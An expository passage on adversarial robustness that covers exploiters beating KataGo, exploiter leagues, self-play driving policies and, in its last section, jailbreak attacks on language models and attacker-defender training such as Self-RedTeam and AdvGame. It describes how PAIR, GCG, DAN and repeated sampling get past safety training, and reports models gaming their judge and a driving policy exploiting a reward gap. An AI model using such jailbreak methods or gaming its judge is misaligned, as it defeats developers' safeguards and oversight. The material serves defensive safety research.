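The defence also seems to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The version from before the nine rounds won 66% of its games against the final version when both used 4,096 visits. An equilibrium policy would not have this drawback, but a program with limited training may have to choose between training against attacks and training for ordinary play.

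#### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that had lost to the ring attack all seemed to use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring regions. A ring can stretch across much of the board, so this design was an obvious possible cause of the losses. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained the new network from scratch by self-play. The resulting program won two of three games against professionals. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits a move.

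Although the 2023 exploiter is a weak player, it won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits without any new training. After further training it won 78%, even though the program used 65,536 visits. The exploiter's total training compute was nearly five times the program's, but most of that went into the earlier attack on KataGo. The further training took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the program.

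So the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays itself may stop exploring. A result from Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, complicates this explanation. They trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. One was convolutional, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Both played the 2023 exploiter from 24 positions in which a ring had already formed. The exploiter won 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

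The convolutional network had never played itself, yet it also misjudged rings. This fits Wu's explanation that the data contain too few rings, which is probably true of both human games and self-play. The mixed network did much better, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new exploiter against it. Every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried also did well against the 2023 exploiter but failed against a new exploiter.

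KataGo's volunteers have kept training and releasing stronger networks, including a large one in April 2026. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train an exploiter against any KataGo network later than May 2024, so it isn't known whether the current version still has the weakness.

### Three measures that fall short of zero exploitability

No Go program is likely to bring its exploitability to zero, so Tseng and colleagues propose three more practical standards.

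A program is **human-robust** against a given set of opponents if no competent human could reliably get a much better result by taking over some of its decisions. An all-knowing observer chooses when the human steps in, so the human doesn't have to see the danger coming. But the human gets no hints about what will happen next and must do better consistently and on purpose, so lucky moves don't count.

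Every program in the table fails this test. An amateur who took over in time would capture the group inside the ring or refuse to give away the two stones. But a program can pass the test and still be highly exploitable if its mistakes are too subtle for humans to notice.

**A high training cost for an exploiter.** Let $x$ be the program's policy, and let $c(y)$ be the computation needed to train an exploiter $y$ that uses no more computation per move than the program does. The cost of beating the program in at least a share $1-p$ of games is

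$$C_p(x) = \min_y \{\, c(y) : \Pr(y \text{ beats } x) \ge 1-p \,\}.$$

Each successful attack gives only an upper bound on the compute needed to exploit a program, since somebody may find an attack that needs less. Repeating the program's own training should produce an equal opponent, which wins half the time, so winning 50% of games takes at most 100% of the program's training compute. The ring exploiter used far less than that, 9%, against the May 2024 version of KataGo. The transformer program's exploiter used 467%, so that attack alone doesn't show that the program can be exploited with little compute.

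The standard also depends on what the attacker has access to. Anyone with a full copy of the program can win half their games against it by running the copy, without any training.

The third standard is how quickly a program's results against an exploiter improve as the program searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly it improves against a copy of itself whose search is fixed. The defended programs do fairly well against the gift exploiter and against the separately trained ring exploiter, whose win rate fell from 81% to 4% when its opponent searched eight times as much. They do poorly against the strongest ring exploiters. The one trained against the May 2024 version still won 56% of games after a sixteenfold increase in its opponent's search.

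Wang and colleagues examined positions from games that KataGo lost. More search helped: in ten positions where KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But an exploiter that had trained against deeper search set traps that took more moves to play out. KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 against a less trained exploiter. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

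### Leagues of exploiters

Exploiters can find weaknesses that self-play misses, so a designer can include them in training from the start. AlphaStar, a 2019 program that reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league that included exploiters. Its main agents learned to beat the whole league, including earlier versions of its members. Some exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, and others looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with such populations may produce more robust agents than ordinary self-play, as do Tseng and colleagues.

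Li, Ding and colleagues tested this in the fighting game Street Fighter II (*FightLadder*, 2024). They trained agents with five methods, all starting from an agent that had learned to beat the game's built-in opponent. They then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained an exploiter against it. The two figures in each cell are for agents playing on the left and right of the screen.

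| Training method | Rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no two-player training | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning side by side | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, with one learning faster | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

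Policy-space response oracles adds strong replies to a growing population, as the bargaining agents in Deal or No Deal did with their library.

The league's left-hand agent is rated 600 points above the simplest method's, a lead that on this scale corresponds to winning about 97% of games. Yet exploiters beat the league's agent 94% of the time and the simplest method's 96%. Training in a league made the agent much stronger against other agents but barely reduced its losses to opponents trained to exploit it.

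These agents were not very good at the game, which limits what the test shows about leagues. The built-in opponent could beat most of them, and human players could beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics such as defending and kicking low at the right moment. Li and colleagues' league was also small, with one main agent and three exploiters on each side. A league with far more computation might do better, but AlphaStar's success at StarCraft II doesn't show that its league did, just as KataGo's victories didn't show that it was safe from exploitation.

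In theory, training against exploiters should help. If each exploiter were an exact best response, and the agent always learned the best reply to all of them together, there would eventually be no new exploiters to find and the process would reach an equilibrium. But Go has around 10^172 possible positions, so this could take an astronomical number of rounds.

Real exploiters also tend to stop at the first weakness they can exploit. Wu points out that fights around a ring differ in the size of the ring, the state of the group inside it, the liberties of every group nearby and much else. He expects any one exploiter to find only one or two of these variations. This would explain why KataGo learned to beat eight successive ring exploiters but still lost to the ninth.

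Over the nine rounds, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find a wide range of attacks with less computation, or letting the program keep learning while it is in use, so that an attacker no longer has a fixed target.

Wang and colleagues found that beating a KataGo trained on ring positions took more computation than beating the original. With far more of this training, exploiting KataGo might take too much computation for anyone to attempt. KataGo would then meet the second of the three standards, although it would still be exploitable in principle.

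### How much the weakness matters

Most people who use KataGo want a practice partner or an analysis of their own games. Professionals and amateurs had used it this way since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. If $D$ is the distribution of positions in ordinary games, rings are so rare that misjudging them barely affects average performance. Wu's decision to devote only a few tenths of a percent of self-play to rings makes sense for these users, who would gain little from a program that was harder to exploit but weaker at ordinary Go.

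As with the Diplomacy agents, this argument depends on the opponents staying the same. Now that the method is public, anyone can learn it and try it against a bot, as Pelrine did. A bot that plays strangers for a ranking or a prize is likely to face some opponents who build rings on purpose.

Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues are mainly concerned with the assumption that AI systems become reliable in the worst case as their average performance improves. Go should have favoured this, because KataGo is far better than humans, an attacker can only make legal moves, and self-play constantly supplies opponents trying to win. Yet years of excellent results showed no sign of the ring weakness.

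Average strength is still some evidence that a program is hard to exploit. Wang and colleagues tried several simple hand-written attacks on the patched KataGo, and none worked well. The ring exploiter needed over 100 times as much training as the one that relied on passing. In becoming strong, KataGo had probably lost many easier weaknesses, but its strength was a poor guide to whether any serious ones remained. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how common such weaknesses are in other systems.

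A developer could make an attack harder by keeping the program private, since the exploiters had unlimited access to a frozen copy of KataGo's network. Privacy helps less once a similar program is public, because people can adapt an attack from one to the other. The ring exploiter won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without further training. But human players who had learned the method from games against KataGo adapted it much better and have used it to beat FineArt, whose code and network are not public.

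## Driving: rare accidents without a deliberate opponent

Few people on the road want a self-driving car to crash, whereas a player who builds rings against a Go program wants it to lose. Driving is a general-sum game, in which road users compete a little over who goes first but share a strong interest in avoiding collisions. They also play far from optimally. They look at their phones, misjudge gaps and brake for no visible reason. The designer of a driving agent usually has no enemy to plan for, but can't assume that other drivers will choose a best response.

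### Learning to drive among copies

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy by self-play without recordings of human driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users on a variant of one of eight maps. Every road user starts at a random place and must reach a series of random points. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs.

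An agent earns reward for reaching its goals, making progress and keeping to its lane. It loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, reversing and harsh acceleration. A collision at a speed of $v$ metres per second costs

$$\alpha + 0.1\,|v|,$$

where the simulator draws $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 3 for each agent. It varies the weights on most of the other terms too. One neural network controls all the agents and receives each agent's own weights as an input, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. No agent can see another's weights or goals.

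Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a defensive driver that could stay safe without other drivers' cooperation. They therefore had up to 5% of agents sometimes fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The objective is still average-case, but the distribution $D$ includes many bad drivers.

The variety is limited because, as *TerraZero* (2026) and *SHRED* (2026) both point out, all of Gigaflow's agents use the same physical model of movement. A simulated pedestrian therefore moves like a very small car. *SHRED* gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians their own motion models, rewards and goals.

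Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a single policy on three public benchmarks without training it on any of them. The table compares its results with the best earlier ones they list, which came from systems that other researchers had designed or trained for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Measure | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | Driving score out of 100 | 92 | 83 |
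| nuPlan, Val14 | Overall score out of 100 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Scenarios with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% |

These are impressive results for a policy that had never seen human driving. But the paper misleadingly describes some of the tests as taking place among human drivers. In nuPlan and Waymax, a simple formula sets the other cars' acceleration from their speed and the gap ahead. Waymax's cars follow paths that human drivers took, but they don't respond as those drivers would have.

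The Gigaflow policy had 187 collisions in Waymax's 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of them and judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car drove into the policy's car or the scenario began with a collision already happening. Each scenario lasts eight seconds and covers less than 100 metres, so the whole test covers less than 4,500 km. It can reveal common mistakes, but it is far too short to measure the risk of a serious accident.

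### Three million kilometres between incidents

To measure rarer failures, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran long simulations in Gigaflow itself. The policy drove an average of 3 million km before it collided with anything or left the road. For human drivers, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. These figures differ by a factor of 33, so the comparison with the policy depends heavily on where people drive and what counts as a crash.

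The simulated traffic was also much easier than real traffic. All 50 cars in each world used the same policy, with the penalty for collisions set to its maximum. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement, used regular traffic lights and let the policy make 15 decisions a second, compared with about three in training. The smallest vehicle was 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so there were no pedestrians.

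The figure is therefore a self-play score, like an Overcooked agent's score when paired with a copy of itself. It shows that the policy very rarely makes a mistake among cautious copies of itself. A policy that failed this test would be a poor choice for real roads, but passing it is only weak evidence that a policy would drive well among people.

Simulation solves one problem with measuring rare events, the amount of driving required. If crashes happen independently at a rate of $r$ per kilometre, the chance of driving $L$ kilometres without one is $e^{-rL}$. To be 95% confident that a car crashes less than once per 829,000 km, a tester needs about three times that distance without a crash, or 2.5 million km. Gigaflow simulates a million kilometres for under $5, so this would cost about $12.

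No amount of simulated driving, however, can reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out. Suppose a car meets such a danger once every 10,000 km and crashes in 1% of these encounters. This alone would cause one crash per million km, three times the rate in the simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perceiving the road through cameras and other sensors.

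### Who gives way in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) built a similar system that they hope to use on real roads in Tartu, Estonia. They trained it on a map of the city, using far less driving than Gigaflow and networks about a tenth the size. Their better network collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenarios, about five times as often as the Gigaflow policy.

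In the most revealing test, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road marked with a give-way line. The same policy drove both cars, which would have collided if neither had changed speed. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of encounters. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter.

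The copies had evidently learned to avoid each other without learning the human rule. Counting collisions among copies can't reveal this problem, because both cars follow the same convention. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and might not react in time when it pulled out.

The policy also took advantage of a gap in its reward. The reward penalized crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the policy's own lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed, the policy had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. Exploitability would not measure this failure, since no other player needs to do anything to cause it.

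In training, careful drivers depended on others to avoid collisions. Each car's penalty for collisions had a random weight between 0 and 1, and 49% of collisions involved at least one car with a weight below 0.1. If collisions were unrelated to the weights, the figure would have been 19%. When one driver was careless, the other's care made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision is a joint effort and that there is a limit to what one driver can do alone.

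### Staying close to human driving

Human data can help an agent learn driving conventions. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained driving agents by self-play with a small penalty for departing from a network that imitates human drivers. That network learned from only 30 minutes of driving. Diplodocus used a similar penalty in Diplomacy.

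The tests used 10,000 new traffic scenes, first with copies of the agent driving every car and then with one agent among cars that repeated human drivers' recorded movements. The table also includes an agent trained alongside the recorded drivers instead of copies of itself.

| Agent | Collisions among copies | Collisions beside recorded drivers | Reached its goal beside recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
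| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| Trained beside recorded drivers, with human penalty | 10.3% | 11.4% | 72.7% |
| Imitation only | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |

The ordinary self-play agent collided three times as often when driving among recorded humans as when driving among copies of itself. The human penalty nearly halved its collisions in mixed traffic and made it slightly safer among copies. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched examples and found that the agent with the penalty kept a greater distance from other cars and anticipated them better.

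Cornelisse and Vinitsky also claim that self-play with the penalty outperforms training beside recorded drivers. The self-play agent did reach its goal more often, but it also collided more often, in 14.7% of cases compared with 11.4%. A designer who cares mostly about collisions would therefore prefer training beside recorded drivers. The imitation network collided about as often as the self-play agent with the penalty, but it left the road much more often and reached far fewer goals.

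Recorded drivers are a poor substitute for real ones because they don't react. If the agent stops in front of a recorded car, that car drives into it, whereas a human would probably brake. The test may also favour human-like agents, because an agent that exactly repeats what the original driver did will almost always fit safely into the recorded traffic, even if it can't cope with anything else. Cornelisse and Vinitsky accept that an agent's compatibility with people can only be properly measured by having it drive among them.

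They and others returned to the method in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), again using 30 minutes of human driving, this time with about 60 years of simulated self-play. They report markedly better coordination with stand-ins for human drivers. Agents trained without the human data could be aggressive and squeeze through narrow gaps, while agents trained with it waited for others to pass.

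*SPACeR* (2025) instead uses a large model of human driving to reward the agent for acting as people do. *TerraZero* argues that a penalty like Cornelisse and Vinitsky's keeps self-play from exploring beyond the recorded behaviour. This matters most in emergencies, because half an hour of ordinary driving contains few good examples of how to handle them. But an agent that ignores human conventions will also cause some emergencies.

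### Why a car can't prepare for everything

All these agents aim to do well on average over some distribution of traffic. A designer worried about drivers missing from that distribution might instead try to guard against the worst possible behaviour. Suppose two cars are approaching each other in neighbouring lanes, each at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and are 20 metres apart, half a second from passing. If the oncoming driver swerves across then, braking or steering won't reliably prevent a crash.

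If any driver may swerve at any time, every policy that takes the car onto a shared road has the same worst case, a serious crash. A careful driver and a reckless one therefore score the same on the worst-case objective, and the only safe policy is not to move.

Robots in crowds can fail in a similar way. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot's planner rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause found that uncertainty about where people will go has little to do with the problem. In a dense crowd, even a perfect forecast of where people would walk if they ignored the robot may show no gap for it. People usually make room, and a planner that takes this into account can find a way through. On a motorway, a car that froze would also endanger the traffic behind it.

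### The worst case over reasonable behaviour

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which require a car to stay safe whatever other road users do within the limits of reasonable behaviour. The designer minimises over a set $R$ instead of everything that is physically possible, as Lauffer and colleagues did in Overcooked by considering only rational partners.

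For a car following another on a straight road, the assumptions are:

- The front car may brake at any moment, but no harder than $b_{\max}$.
- The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond, and in the worst case accelerates at $a_{\max}$ throughout that time.
- The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$ until it stops.

Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars. A car that brakes at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/2b$ before it stops. The rear car also covers some ground before it starts to brake, by which time its speed may have risen to $v_r + \rho a_{\max}$. The smallest safe gap is the distance that the rear car needs minus the distance that the front car travels while stopping:

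$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response takes 1 second, $a_{\max}$ is 2 metres per second squared, $b_{\min}$ is 4 and $b_{\max}$ is 8. The rear car covers 21 metres before it brakes and 60.5 metres while braking, and the front car takes 25 metres to stop. The gap must be at least 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

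This guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If the designer had assumed that no car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared, the required gap would have been 41.5 metres, and a front car that braked at 8 could then cause a collision at about 39 km/h. Allowing for a front car that stops instantly would require a gap of 81.5 metres. Larger gaps are safer in this situation, but other drivers may keep moving into them and force the car to drop back, which is a mild form of freezing.

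*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that the RSS rules prevent collisions along the direction of travel. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), there would be no accidents if every car followed the RSS rules. But human drivers will sometimes break them, and a car that obeys them can still be in a crash that somebody else causes.

*Algorithmic Ethics* also points out that RSS has to separate acceptable, assertive driving from unacceptable, aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a society accepts. The set $R$ is therefore partly a social choice, which a designer can't derive from the physics of braking or the equilibria of a game.

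### Rare events and deliberate attacks

A designer can have three different aims in mind when asking for a safe car:

- **Low average cost:** the expected cost of crashes and delays, over the distribution $D$ of ordinary traffic, should be as small as possible.
- **Few disasters:** the probability of a serious crash under $D$ should be below some very small limit.
- **Safety against every allowed behaviour:** no behaviour in $R$ should lead to a serious crash, however rare it is.

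A policy can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose one car has a minor bump costing $10,000 every 100,000 km, and another has a fatal crash costing $5 million every 100 million km. The second car costs half as much on average, 5 cents per km instead of 10, but only the first avoids disasters.

A car can also have very few disasters without being safe against every allowed behaviour. Suppose it fails only when the car ahead brakes twice in a particular rhythm, which happens by chance once in a billion kilometres. A regulator who looked only at crash frequency would have little reason to worry.

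That changes if somebody wants to cause a crash. Anyone who discovered the rhythm could use it at any time against every car running the same policy. The risk would then depend on how many people wanted to do this and how easily they could find the weakness, not on how often it came up in ordinary traffic. KataGo's weakness with rings was similar, since rings almost never appeared until people built them on purpose. A trained exploiter is better than random test drives at finding such a weakness because it searches for it directly.

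Other road users may also exploit a car without wanting it to crash. If drivers learn that a certain kind of car always gives way, they can push in front of it at every junction to save a few seconds. This increases the car's average journey time but need not make it less safe.

### Adversaries that drive like people

Optimising for the full worst case suits a race, where the other driver is an opponent. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) does this for two-player zero-sum racing, using a form of fictitious play. The paper also describes an earlier method for ordinary roads, Adversarially Robust Control, which trains a driver against several adversaries at once. This method keeps the driver close to behaviour learned by imitation so that it doesn't adapt too narrowly to those adversaries.

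A designer could also apply the human penalty to the adversary. Let $\tau$ be a model of how people drive and $x$ the policy in training. The adversary $y$ then minimises

$$u(x,y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,\tau),$$

where KL is the same measure of difference from human behaviour that Diplodocus used in Diplomacy. For a single decision, the adversary's best policy chooses each action $a$ with probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{-u(x,a)/\lambda}$. It makes harmful actions more common, but keeps them in proportion to how often people take them.

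Suppose that one driver in 1,000 cuts in so sharply that the car in training crashes and loses 1 point, and that the car loses points for nothing else. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the odds of cutting in rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and the adversary does it 13% of the time. The car therefore gets far more practice with this rare danger than it would in ordinary traffic. Even when $\lambda$ is close to zero, the adversary does only the most harmful thing that people are known to do. An action with zero probability in the human model still has zero probability for the adversary, however harmful it is, so this training can't prepare a car for an attacker who does something no ordinary driver would.

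## Language models trained against an attacker

A jailbreak is a request written to get past a language model's safety training and make it do something its developers have forbidden, such as explaining how to build a weapon. People who write jailbreaks will use anything that works, including requests that no ordinary user would send.

In the usual defense, testers search for requests that produce harmful answers (red-teaming), developers train the model to refuse those requests, and the testers then look for new ones. Two recent methods instead train an attacker and a defender together. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to disguise them, the defender learns to answer safely, and each adapts to the other. Because the attacker is trained to get harmful answers and the defender to avoid giving them, this looks like a two-player zero-sum game, in which an equilibrium policy would protect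 the defender against every attacker.

### What repeated attempts can do

Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to one ordinary request in a million. Its developer can expect ten failures in ten million uses, which may be acceptable. But somebody who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a million attempts, this is

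$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%.$$

An attacker would normally need far fewer attempts than the model's overall failure rate suggests, because most ordinary requests are harmless. If a model fails on one request in a million, but only one request in 10,000 asks for something dangerous and all the failures come from those, it fails on 1% of dangerous requests. An attacker who sends only dangerous requests has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts, and one who adapts after each refusal can do better.

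This argument for worst-case robustness assumes that someone is motivated to cause a failure, that they can try many times, and that a single success does serious harm. A developer can make repeated attempts harder by closing accounts that send suspicious requests. The average failure rate is a good enough guide if the worst outcome is an offensive poem, but not if it is instructions for a weapon, which one person can obtain once and pass on.

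Attempts are not fully independent in practice, but repetition still works. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. The model answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it answered each one once, but 74.0% drew at least one harmful answer when it answered each one 10,000 times. That makes about three million answers, too many for people to read, so a figure like this depends on a very accurate automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the requests by mistake.

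Developers can estimate some of this risk before release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test request was to produce a bad answer, and found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of requests. This let them forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Such forecasts should hold if later requests resemble the tested ones, but they may not hold against an attacker who looks for requests that differ.

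### Self-RedTeam's zero-sum game

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both sides. A round works as follows:

1. The attacker receives a harmful request or a harmless one that resembles it, such as a request for a program that deletes government files or one that reads public government files.
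2. It rewrites the request, trying to make a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look dangerous.
3. The defender answers the new version. Each side can reason privately before it writes.
4. A separate model judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

One part of the payoff depends on whether the answer is harmful, and the other on whether the defender was right to refuse or answer. If each part is worth one point, the payoffs are:

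| Request | Defender's reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Gives a safe answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium is safe against every request. Their proof uses a simpler payoff, in which a harmful answer earns the defender −1, a refusal earns 0, and a good safe answer can earn more. A defender who always refuses never earns less than 0, so the value of the game is at least 0, and an equilibrium defender must earn at least 0 against every attacker. If some request always produced a harmful answer, the defender would earn −1 against an attacker who always sent that request, which is a contradiction.

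This is the minimax guarantee applied to conversation, but it has limits. Liu and colleagues point out that the guarantee describes an equilibrium and doesn't show that training will reach one. A "safe" answer is also only one that the judge scores as safe. In practice, training gives the attacker a bonus for preserving the meaning of the original request and both sides a bonus for correct formatting, so the game is no longer exactly zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat these bonuses as approximate constraints on what each side may do, in which case the guarantee covers only attackers who respect the constraints.

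The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each request, whereas language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the defender's answers are random, the guarantee applies only to the average payoff. For example, if good answers to some request earn 0.5 and harmful ones earn −1, a defender could answer harmfully a third of the time and still average zero. An equilibrium allows this for requests that the attacker never sends, but a real attacker could repeat such a request until it got a harmful answer.

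### Why AdvGame drops the zero-sum payoff

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that the attacker's and defender's interests are not exactly opposed. Their method, AdvGame, trains the two as separate models, and a judge compares two answers at a time. The defender's better answer is the more helpful one if the request is harmless, and the better "deflection" if it is harmful. A deflection engages with the user and offers safe information on a related subject instead of flatly refusing.

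In a zero-sum version, the attacker would win whenever the defender gave a bad answer. It could do this by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting a helpful answer to a harmful request or a deflection of a harmless one. For a harmful request, the payoffs compare like this:

| Defender's reply | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff if zero-sum | Attacker's payoff in AdvGame |
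|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | High | Low | Low |
| Harmful help | Low | High | High |
| Gibberish | Low | High | Low |

Paulus and colleagues think a zero-sum attacker would end up producing gibberish and leave the defender with little practice against real jailbreaks. This objection applies less to Self-RedTeam than to a zero-sum version of AdvGame. Self-RedTeam's judge would probably label gibberish as harmless, so an attacker would still earn more reward by getting a harmful answer.

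They also object to using one model for both roles, because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is itself unsafe. The standard Llama model refused to write attacks, so they used a version without its safety training as the attacker.

Without zero-sum payoffs, the minimax guarantee doesn't apply. Losing it matters less than it would in poker, because the defender reads the request before answering. When a request's purpose is clear, the best answer doesn't depend on who sends it or how often. A defender that had learned the best answer to every such request would be safe whatever the attacker's payoff. But no training run can cover every request, so the attacker's payoff matters mainly because it determines which requests the defender trains on.

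### Results on fixed and adaptive attacks

Paulus and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. WildJailbreak and DAN are fixed collections of jailbreaks, while PAIR and GCG adapt to the model they attack. In PAIR, another language model revises a request after seeing the defender's replies. GCG uses the defender's internal workings to search for text that will jailbreak it, and often produces strings that no human would write. In the last adaptive test, AdvGame's own attacker gets ten tries at each harmful request. All figures except the Arena-Hard scores are percentages.

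| Test | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN attacks that succeed | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR attacks that succeed | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| GCG attacks that succeed | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
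| AdvGame attacker's success | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 | 34.4 | 15.9 | 9.7 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Arena-Hard (general helpfulness) | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame was clearly better against attacks in readable language, except for DAN on Llama. Its models were also more helpful on Arena-Hard. The two methods did about equally well against GCG. Paulus and colleagues deliberately left unreadable attacks out of their training and suggest catching them with separate filters.

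No experiment changed the payoff alone, so it isn't clear how much that change contributed to these gains. AdvGame also used separate models, a larger judge, comparisons instead of scores, and answers from a running average of recent versions of each model. It ran for up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

When the judge scored answers separately instead of comparing them, successful WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to exploit the judge, a danger that also arises in AI debate. Removing the running average raised the figure to 49.5%. Keeping the attacker from improving raised it only to 16.6%, so an adaptive opponent helped less than these details of the training did.

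The Llama comparison may also be unfair to Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues trained its Llama model themselves using the published code, and it lost more than half its score on AlpacaEval 2, another test of helpfulness. Liu and colleagues' own Llama model lost only 13.5%.

Liu and colleagues do have good evidence that an adapting attacker is useful. In their tests, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 51.4% of the time against a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on a fixed set of attacks and 27.2% of the time against a version trained by self-play. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no single tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacker's attacks.

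### Does the attacker's failure show that the defender is safe?

By the end of Self-RedTeam's training, the defender gave harmless answers nearly 100% of the time. But when Liu and colleagues tested the finished Qwen2.5-7B model on WildJailbreak's harmful requests, it still failed on 48.9% of them, down from 86.4%. The version of the 14B model trained on fixed attacks also quickly came close to perfect harmlessness in training, but failed on about half of the same test. A defender's success against its training attacks therefore predicted its exploitability very poorly.

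AdvGame's results also show this. Its attacker succeeded on only 9.7% of requests against the trained Llama model, but GCG succeeded on 24.4% of the same set, and 42% of the fixed DAN attacks worked. The low figure reflects the attacker's limits as much as the defender's strength. It also depends on the number of tries. If all requests were equally hard and all tries independent, ten times as many tries would raise it to 64%. The increase would probably be smaller, since some requests are harder than others.

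An attacker's success rate is only a lower bound on exploitability. The bound is especially loose here because the training attacker can use only a small fraction of the attacks available to a real one. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker sends only one message per round. X-Teaming, an adaptive method that spreads an attack over several messages, succeeded in 88% of cases against the original Qwen2.5-7B and 80% after training. Poker programs had a similar problem when they prepared for a few bet sizes and their opponents used others.

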